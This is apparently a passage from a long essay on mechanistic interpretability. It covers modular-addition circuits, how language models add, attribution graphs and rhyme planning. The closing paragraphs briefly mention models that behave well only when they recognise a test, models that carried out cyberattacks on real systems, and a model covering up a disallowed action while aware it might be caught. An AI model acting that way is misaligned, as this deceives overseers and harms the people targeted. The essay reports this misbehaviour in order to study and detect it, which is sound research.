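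Another test compared the effects of slightly changing each input. The pizza algorithm uses only the average of the inputs, so changing either one should have the same effect. The clock algorithm multiplies them, so the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. The similarity between the two effects was 99% in the fixed-attention network and 33% in the ordinary one.

The team also removed all but one circle from the fixed-attention network. The pizza formula then explained about 99% of the variation in its outputs, compared with 75% for the clock formula. A researcher who had never thought of the pizza algorithm might have thought 75% was a respectable fit and attributed the rest to noise.

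This network got 33% of sums right with one circle and 91% with its three main circles. It had also formed three more circles that work best for the opposite pairs, and it made no mistakes with all six. The ordinary network needed only three circles to get every sum right.

Perhaps only a minority of the networks that learn the task use these two algorithms. Among transformers that got every test sum right, 34% of those with one layer stored the numbers in clear circles, compared with between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. The criterion for a clear circle was strict, so some of the rest could be using imperfect versions of the same algorithms, but others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve.

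### Whether they are one algorithm

If small changes in design lead networks to different algorithms, an explanation of one network may be of little use for understanding another. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, however, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and pizza algorithms are two versions of one procedure, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, after an old result about remainders.

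The exact theorem works on a twelve-hour clock because 12 is 3 × 4. The numbers 8 and 7 leave remainders of 2 and 1 when divided by 3, and these add up to 3, which wraps around to 0. The same numbers leave remainders of 0 and 3 when divided by 4, and these add up to 3. Only 3 o'clock leaves 0 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 4, so the two results together determine the sum of 8 and 7 on the clock.

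The number 59 is prime, so it can't be split in this way. McCracken and colleagues found that neurons instead respond to groups of numbers that lie close together on one of the network's circles. Each group contains the right answer and some wrong ones, which differ from circle to circle. The researchers proved that a few circles are enough to put the right answer ahead. For sums modulo 59, their formula requires eight randomly chosen circles for the right answer to lead by at least a quarter of its own score with 90% probability. It would require only 17 if the modulus were a thousand times larger.

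The evidence covers many more networks than the earlier studies did. The number of circles grew with the logarithm of the modulus in clocks, pizzas and simpler networks. In many networks, the team could replace the neurons with fitted waves without losing any accuracy, although the later layers of transformers needed a more complicated formula. Networks that added modulo 66, which is not prime, tended to use circles that group numbers exactly by their remainder when divided by a factor of 66.

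On this account, clocks and pizzas still differ in detail. McCracken and colleagues compare them to two programs that search a network of links in the same order but store their lists differently. Whether the programs count as the same depends on what someone wants to explain. The template predicts how many circles a neural network will need, but not which sums a neural network with a single circle will get wrong.

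A later paper by some of the same researchers, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), made a stronger claim. It examined a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained, looking at the neurons belonging to one circle in each. The clock account predicts that the activity of these neurons lies on a circle, with all input pairs that have the same sum at the same point, while the pizza account predicts a filled disc. The activity formed a disc in both networks, and two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation. In both, the neurons were also most active when the two inputs were close together, which was supposed to be distinctive of pizza networks.

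The team found the same similarity across hundreds of newly trained networks and concluded that the clock, though possible in theory, does not arise naturally. They also proved that it can't arise if each first-layer neuron adds one wave for each input and the network treats the two inputs alike. Networks that received the inputs side by side, instead of added together, produced a doughnut shape, and the disc is a flattened version of that shape.

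This is strong evidence about the first layer, because the two accounts made different predictions about it and the team tested those predictions on the original networks. It does not explain why the two designs differed so much in Zhong and colleagues' measurements. Those measurements concern the final output, which combines several circles, so two networks might share a first step and still differ in their output. Researchers have described these networks in three ways since 2023, although they could read every weight and test all 3,481 possible sums.

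The choice of description can also hide a simple algorithm. Earlier researchers had reported that networks trained to multiply, instead of add, used all frequencies in no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) analyses such a network by treating the nonzero numbers as powers of a single base. Modulo 7, for instance, the powers of 3, starting from exponent 0, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. The numbers 2 and 6 have exponents 2 and 3, so their product has exponent 5, which makes it 5. Multiplying the numbers therefore amounts to adding their exponents, which a network can do on a clock. This pattern is hidden when the numbers are kept in their usual order.

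### How language models add

Language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, and researchers have described how they do it in seemingly opposite ways. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that three models use a form of the clock algorithm. The models represent a number as a helix, which combines a straight line for the number's size with circles on which positions repeat at regular intervals. In one model, layers 14 to 18 combine the helices of the two inputs into a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. In some layers, a helix with nine parameters matched the activity better than a general-purpose description with 27 dimensions.

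To add 8 and 7 without wrapping around at 12, a model could use a circle with ten positions, one for each final digit. Each step is 36 degrees, so 8 is at 288 degrees and 7 is at 252. These add up to 540 degrees, a full turn plus 180, which is the position of 5. If the line shows that the sum is around 15, the answer must be 15.

Nikankin and colleagues had reached a different conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They describe a "bag of heuristics" in which many neurons each apply simple rules to some sums. One neuron, for example, raises the scores of the answers "5", "05" and "005". The researchers classify it by two rules, one for results from 4 to 6 and one for results that match the pattern 005. Enough of these rules together can pick out the right answer, even though no single neuron does the addition.

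The two accounts can describe the same neurons. Suppose a neuron's activity follows a wave that repeats every ten numbers and peaks at results ending in 5. If the neuron fires only when the wave is above half its peak value, it will fire for results ending in 4, 5 or 6. A researcher who looks at this neuron alone will find a rule about final digits, while one who looks at many such neurons, with peaks at different digits, will find a circle.

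The two accounts conflict over whether the rules form a system. If the final digit is represented as a position on a circle, rotating that position by 36 degrees should raise the digit by one for every sum. Separately learned rules give no reason to expect such a regular change.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind on the language model Llama-3.1-8B, using questions about months, weekdays and hours. To find the month seven months after August, the model adds 8 and 7 to get 15 and then converts 15 into March. Researchers might have expected it to rotate around a circle instead, because it stores the months in one.

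Activation patching separates these possibilities because rotation around a circle of months would put 3 and 15 at the same position. The team copied activity from questions about months into ordinary addition problems. When two month questions had the same answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15, the patched model gave different numbers. It gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never gave a month. When the team instead copied activity from "6 + 8 =" into questions about months, the model answered "February" about as often as it normally answers such questions correctly.

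The activity for the word "August" contained the circle of months. But at the position where the model calculates, the team could not find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, after the model had already combined the two numbers in layer 18. A probe that found the circle would have supported a correct claim about what the model represents, but a researcher could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about how the model adds.

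Feucht and colleagues tested the circles for ordinary numbers by training probes on addition problems and then using them to set the sum in questions about months, weekdays and hours. The answers changed as predicted. This is better evidence for a system than a good fit to the activity, because the probes were not trained on these questions. But the circles had to be enlarged to ten times their normal size, which the researchers take as a sign that the circles alone may not fully control the later layers. Activity that large may also have effects that never occur in normal use.

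The patched model's mistakes also fit the circles. It sometimes answered 114 instead of 14. The circles the team found repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers, and 100 is a multiple of all of these, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle. The team suggests that the model does not represent hundreds in these questions because the sums are always small. Separate rules for different ranges of numbers would not predict this error.

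The team also traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons. These 28 fall into separate clusters, each of which computes the sum for a circle with a different period. This result supports the view that the rules and the circles describe different levels of one mechanism, at least in this model and for these sums. It doesn't show that every heuristic in the earlier study belongs to a circle.

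Feucht and colleagues found the same 28 neurons at work in all the tasks. But *Artificial Unintelligence?* (2026) used a different method, searching for each task's circuit independently, and found that the circuits shared few neurons. This could mean that the tasks have separate mechanisms, or that many sets of neurons can do the same job, as in the XOR network, and the searches chose different ones. If a model used the same 280 neurons for two tasks and each search picked 28 of them at random, the two circuits would share only about three neurons on average.

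## Tests that separate a mechanism from a model that fits

Many of the errors in the disputes over LIP and over artificial networks came to light only when someone ran a check that others could have run earlier. Eight checks cover the main ones:

1. State whether the claim concerns behaviour, representation or cause. In the experiment by Katz and colleagues, LIP activity predicted the monkeys' choices better than MT activity did, but only silencing MT made the choices worse.
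2. Build the strongest rival. When Latimer and colleagues gave their ramping model a baseline firing rate, stepping's lead of 31 neurons to 9 shrank to a roughly even split.
3. Find inputs on which the rivals disagree. An observer who adds up samples and one who waits for an extreme sample can be equally accurate overall, but they tend to choose differently when the strongest sample points against the total.
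4. Simulate data with the awkward features of real data. Latimer's simulated ramping neurons lacked the late spikes of real neurons, so the simulations did not expose the error that those spikes caused.
5. Compare with a null model. Probes for sentiment easily beat guessing in BERT, but they did about as well in copies with random weights.
6. Examine single cases as well as averages. Neurons that each jump once, at different times, average to a smooth ramp.
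7. Intervene and watch for compensation. The monkeys' bias faded while their LIP neurons were still silent, and in GPT-2 small, backup heads took over at once.
8. Predict a result that played no part in the fit. Wang and colleagues predicted from their algorithm that GPT-2 small would make more mistakes if both names appeared twice, and it did.

Not every claim needs to pass all eight tests. A claim that some activity causes a choice requires an intervention, unlike a claim that the activity only represents the coming choice. Even if an explanation passes every test, another may also be possible, because researchers can rule out only the alternatives they have thought of. In the small XOR network, for example, two different algorithms had perfect scores.

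### Building an attribution graph

A claim about poetry shows how the tests work. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku represents possible rhymes before it starts a line, and then writes the line to end on one of them. They found this with attribution graphs, a method from *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). An attribution graph is a diagram of how features influence one another and the output on one prompt.

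The method starts with a transcoder. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, it looks at what goes into an MLP layer and uses a few features to predict what comes out. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones:

predicted output of layer L = sum of (feature's activity × its output vector for layer L), over all features in layers 1 to L

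Training rewards accurate predictions and penalises having many features active at once. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers used a transcoder with 30 million features.

Replacing the MLP layers with these features gives a replacement model that is easier to read than the original but less accurate. In tests on a smaller 18-layer model, the best replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. These tests left out the easiest prompts, on which the original was at least 80% confident. In an outside replication, Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism*, the best transcoder reached a token accuracy of 59%.

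To study one prompt, the researchers correct the replacement in two ways. They add error nodes that supply any difference between the predicted and real outputs, and they fix the attention patterns to those from the original run. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but because the corrections guarantee this match, it is no evidence that the two work the same way.

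Suppose a layer's actual output in some direction is 10, with 6 coming from the features and 4 from the error node. If a researcher halves the input that drives those features, their contribution falls to 3 while the error node stays at 4, so the graph predicts an output of 7. In the original model, the 4 assigned to the error node might also depend on that input and fall to 2, making the output 5. Ameisen and colleagues therefore test their graphs by changing activity in the original model and comparing the results with the graphs' predictions.

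Each arrow in the graph shows how much one feature adds to another's input, calculated as the first feature's activity multiplied by the strength of the connection. Lindsey and colleagues use the example of a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. If a "Texas" feature has an activity of 2 and a connection of 1.5 to a "say Austin" feature, it adds 3 to that feature's input. The contributions from all the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features in the real model and added "California" features, the model answered "Sacramento".

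A full graph can have millions of arrows, even for a short prompt. Pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so researchers group similar features by hand. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph shows what information moved from one word to another but doesn't explain why it moved.

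### The rhyme experiments

Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the first line of a couplet, about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected the model to improvise, choosing a word that fit the rhyme and the meaning only when it reached the end of the line.

In the graph, features for the sound of "it" fed features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" and "habit" features then fed features that promoted "rabbit" at the end of that line.

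The researchers then intervened in the model by suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and adding a "green" feature from another poem, one position at a time. The probability of the last word changed only when they intervened at the line break. Suppressing "rabbit" also changed the wording in the middle of the line to suit "habit". When they let the model rewrite the whole line, with 500 samples per experiment, the line's structure changed to suit the new ending.

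Finally, they injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. In one poem, after a first line about moonlight, the model originally ended the next line with "night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

### How the claim does on the tests

| Test | Result for the 2025 evidence |
|---|---|
| State the claim | Passed: the claim is causal |
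| Build the strongest rival | Partly passed: the team tested improvisation but not a subtler rival |
| Find inputs on which the rivals disagree | Partly passed: the middle of the line changed, but the change has more than one explanation |
| Simulate awkward data | Not run |
| Compare with a null model | Partly passed: the team tried other positions but reported no random features |
| Examine single cases | Passed for some poems, failed as a claim about all of them |
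| Intervene and watch for compensation | Passed on intervention; no clear test of a fallback |
| Predict a new result | Passed, but without preregistration or blinding |

There is strong evidence against pure improvisation, in which the model chooses a rhyme only at the end of the line. Suppressing "rabbit" at the line break affected the last word, but it should have had little effect if the model had not yet chosen a rhyme.

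Injecting a word is weaker evidence than suppressing one. Suppression tests whether the model normally relies on a signal, while injection tests only whether the model can respond to it, as electrical stimulation did in LIP. The 70% figure comes from injections, so it doesn't measure how often the model plans. The injected words also overrode the rhyme, since "green" does not rhyme with "light". One line listed as a success ends in "hare" instead of "rabbit", which suggests that the feature represents the animal as well as the word.

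This allows a subtler rival explanation than improvisation. The features active at the line break might make certain themes more likely throughout the next line, even if nothing in the model works backwards from the last word. With "green" active, the line would be more likely to mention meadows or use the word "verdant", and "green" would then be a natural ending.

Two results count against this rival explanation. Adding "green" at other positions had no effect, although we might expect a general push towards greenery to work from several places. The word "like", which the "rabbit" features helped to produce, has no special connection with rabbits. Neither result is decisive, because later words may draw more heavily on the line break than on other positions, and comparisons often involve animals. A better test would inject words that need particular grammar, because a drift in theme would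 not change the grammar to fit them. If the planned ending is "owl", the model should write "an" before it, and if the planned ending is a plural subject, the verb should agree with it.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that the transcoder may have missed the features or that the model may not always plan. The claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes is therefore well supported for some poems but not as a general rule. The researchers present their case studies as existence proofs and call them a biased sample, because the method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The individual cases are clear, unlike those in LIP, which averages had hidden, but nobody knows how typical they are.

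If the model does not always plan, it must have another way to rhyme. It might use that method when researchers suppress a plan, so a small effect would not show that the plan was unimportant. To test for this, researchers would have to remove every candidate word from the line break and check whether the model still rhymes.

The researchers made some predictions in advance, labelling and grouping the features before they measured the effects of their interventions. But some agreement with the graph was automatic, because their technique holds features at chosen values up to a certain layer, so direct effects before that layer have to match. They therefore give most weight to changes in what the model writes, which the technique does not guarantee.

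A simulation test would use a model known to rhyme without planning. If the method also detected a plan in that model, the result for Claude 3.5 Haiku would be much weaker evidence of planning. Nobody understands any language model's rhyming well enough to run this test, but later work on other models comes close to it.

### Rhymes in other models

Ameisen, who worked on the original study, returned to the question in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026). The paper splits planning into two conditions. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word causes the model to produce that word later. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to write a lead-up that suits the word.

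A successful probe doesn't show that either condition holds. If a model always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could probably read its future outputs in advance, but counting like this takes no planning. Forward planning can also occur without backward planning. Given "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin" and later use that representation to output the word. But the next word would be "is" whatever the capital was, so the representation of "Austin" need not have caused the model to output "is".

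Hanna and Ameisen first tested whether five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, plan one word ahead. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" before it can write "accountant". The largest model chose "an" correctly over 80% of the time, while the two smallest always chose "a". Turning off the features for the planned word made correct uses of "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five helped models that had failed, while multiplying random features did not. The random features provide the null comparison that was missing from the poem tests.

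Rhyming worked differently. Hanna and Ameisen tested the models on 985 first lines, and the largest model produced a proper rhyme about 60% of the time. That model usually began the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending caused the model to attend back to the first line and retrieve the rhyming sound.

To test for planning, Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line with features for another sound. About 40% of the new lines from the largest models ended in the new rhyme, so there was forward planning. The words in the middle of the line also changed, which might look like backward planning.

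They then checked whether the new words helped the model reach the new rhyme. They removed the last word from both the original line and the changed line, and asked the model to finish each while they steered it towards the new rhyme. The model produced that rhyme about equally often with either line. Without steering, the changed lines still led to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. The intervention had changed the middle of the line without clearly preparing for the new ending.

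This weakens part of the evidence from Claude 3.5 Haiku, because a change in the middle of a line is not enough to show that the model is working backwards from the planned word. The printed examples, such as a line about the path of "a lone white rabbit", do look purposeful, but they are only a few successes. Running the same completion test on Haiku's changed lines would show whether they lead to the planned word more often than the original lines do. A drift in theme could also produce that result, so the test would need to include planned words that require particular grammar.

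The Qwen results also give the method some support. Hanna and Ameisen used a closely related kind of graph and found little long-range planning, so such graphs do not produce evidence of a plan in every model that rhymes. They did find a few features that seemed to plan short phrases, such as "in the night", and these features were more common in larger models.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models at more than ten sizes. In all three families, linear probes could decode the coming rhyme from activity at the line break, and the signal grew stronger with size. But patching that activity showed that only Gemma-3-27B relied on it. In that model, the signal that controlled the rhyme moved from the first line's rhyming word to the line break at around layer 30.

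The representation claim therefore holds much more widely than the causal claim. Patching one position could miss a plan that the model also stores elsewhere, so the negative results don't rule out planning. Still, a probe alone would have suggested planning in models where patching found no sign that they used the signal.

Neither study can settle what Claude 3.5 Haiku does, because its weights are not public and the open models may rhyme differently. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence from Haiku as qualitative and proposes much simpler techniques for detecting planning, which it tries on rhymes and question answering. Simpler techniques make it easier to test many models, which matters if only some of them plan.

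### Where the comparison with brains breaks down

Measurement caused much of the LIP dispute, but it is hardly a problem in an artificial network. Researchers can also repeat a run exactly, apart from small rounding differences on some hardware, whereas a monkey is never in the same state on two trials. They can therefore change one number in the network and attribute any difference in the output to that change.

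Researchers can also undo an intervention on a network completely by restoring its original weights, whereas monkeys that received muscimol in one session carried whatever they had learned into the next. Anyone with access to those weights can make a thousand copies of the network and treat each one differently. Most of the eight tests therefore take little effort, so skipping them is harder to excuse than in neuroscience.

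Access to AI models is sometimes worse, though. Another laboratory can train its own monkeys on the random-dot task, but outsiders can't look inside Claude 3.5 Haiku unless Anthropic lets them. Neuroscientists also start out knowing more about the parts, such as how LIP connects to other areas. Researchers have no such map of a language model to help them guess which components might hold a rhyme, and the evidence from Gemma and Qwen suggests that a map of one model might not apply to another.

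Complete measurements also don't guarantee a short explanation. A yes-or-no rule for 20 binary inputs can be written as a table of about a million one-bit answers. Shortening a description by one bit halves the number of possible descriptions, so there are too few short ones to cover every rule. Fewer than one rule in 500 has a description at least 10 bits shorter than the table.

Unlike a random rule, a network that reliably adds or rhymes must have some regularity. But training rewards accurate outputs, whether or not people can summarise the mechanism that produces them. Lindsey and colleagues say their most consistent finding is the massive complexity behind even simple responses, and they suspect that only an overwhelmingly large graph could describe the mechanisms faithfully. LIP researchers argued about whether neurons followed a theory with a single variable, but nobody has a theory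 that simple to test for most of what a language model does.

### What an explanation has to provide

The philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver argued in 2011 that a model in neuroscience explains a phenomenon only if its variables correspond to components, activities or properties of the mechanism behind it, and the relations between those variables correspond to causal relations in the mechanism. The model may still leave out detail. By this standard, a drift-diffusion model that fits reaction times describes the decision but does not explain it until researchers find what in the brain carries the running total of evidence.

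*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) builds a similar requirement into its definition of the field. Explanations must concern the model itself, refer to things that really exist in it, describe how its components interact to produce the behaviour, and be falsifiable. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue that the field needs philosophers as ongoing partners to clarify its concepts and refine its methods.

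Attribution graphs have difficulty meeting the mapping requirement because their features belong to the transcoder and not to the original model. Cammarata criticises this indirect approach for the same reason, and argues for studying the network's own neurons and circuits. Neurons are real parts of the network, but an individual neuron may not be the right part for an explanation. A plan to say "rabbit" could be a pattern across many neurons, just as the running total in LIP could be. To connect a transcoder feature to the original model, researchers must intervene on the original model's activity and observe the predicted effect. This evidence exists for the "rabbit" features but not for features that appear only in a graph.

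A more practical view is that researchers need only enough understanding to predict and control a model. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Engels and colleagues, announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from "ambitious reverse-engineering". The team now tries to solve safety problems directly and measures its progress on proxy tasks, which are smaller problems with checkable results. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, Neel Nanda's first example was Anthropic's work on whether Claude 4.5 Sonnet recognises that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, researchers want to find and remove that signal, which doesn't require knowing every step that produced it.

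This approach has an advantage over judging explanations by how convincing they look, because it is easy to see when a method fails at its task. But prediction and control are different goals. A probe at the line break could predict the coming rhyme in all three families that Ma and Rui tested, while changing the activity there controlled the rhyme in only one model. People can monitor a model with a signal that it doesn't use, as long as the signal keeps tracking the behaviour, but to change the behaviour they need a signal that the model does use. For both goals, success on the tested inputs may not carry over to new ones, where knowing the mechanism would help most.

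Others hold that several descriptions of a network can be true at once, either because they describe the same process at different levels or because the network runs several processes side by side. Rules about digits and positions on circles seem to describe Llama's addition at different levels. On the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues found two processes, one going from Dallas to Texas to Austin and the other directly from Dallas to Austin. A researcher who insisted on a single mechanism would have to leave one of them out.

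We can accept several descriptions of a system without accepting every one that fits. If two accounts are both true, they can't predict opposite results from the same intervention. On one account, Claude 3.5 Haiku writes towards a chosen word; on another, it merely drifts towards a theme. These accounts make different predictions about "an" before "owl", so an experiment can distinguish them.

Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed its aims. For years, it mainly tried to understand networks' mechanisms fully, by breaking the networks into interpretable components and describing how these interact. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models' cognition at different levels of abstraction. One reason is that newer models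 can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their written output may reveal less. Another is that models have misbehaved in ways that need investigation, including cyberattacks on real systems.

Lindsey notes that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what drove its decision. These two claims need different evidence. A probe might show that the model represented the possibility of getting caught just before it covered up a disallowed action. To test whether that representation drove the cover-up, investigators would have to rerun the episode with the representation removed and see whether the model still covered up the action.
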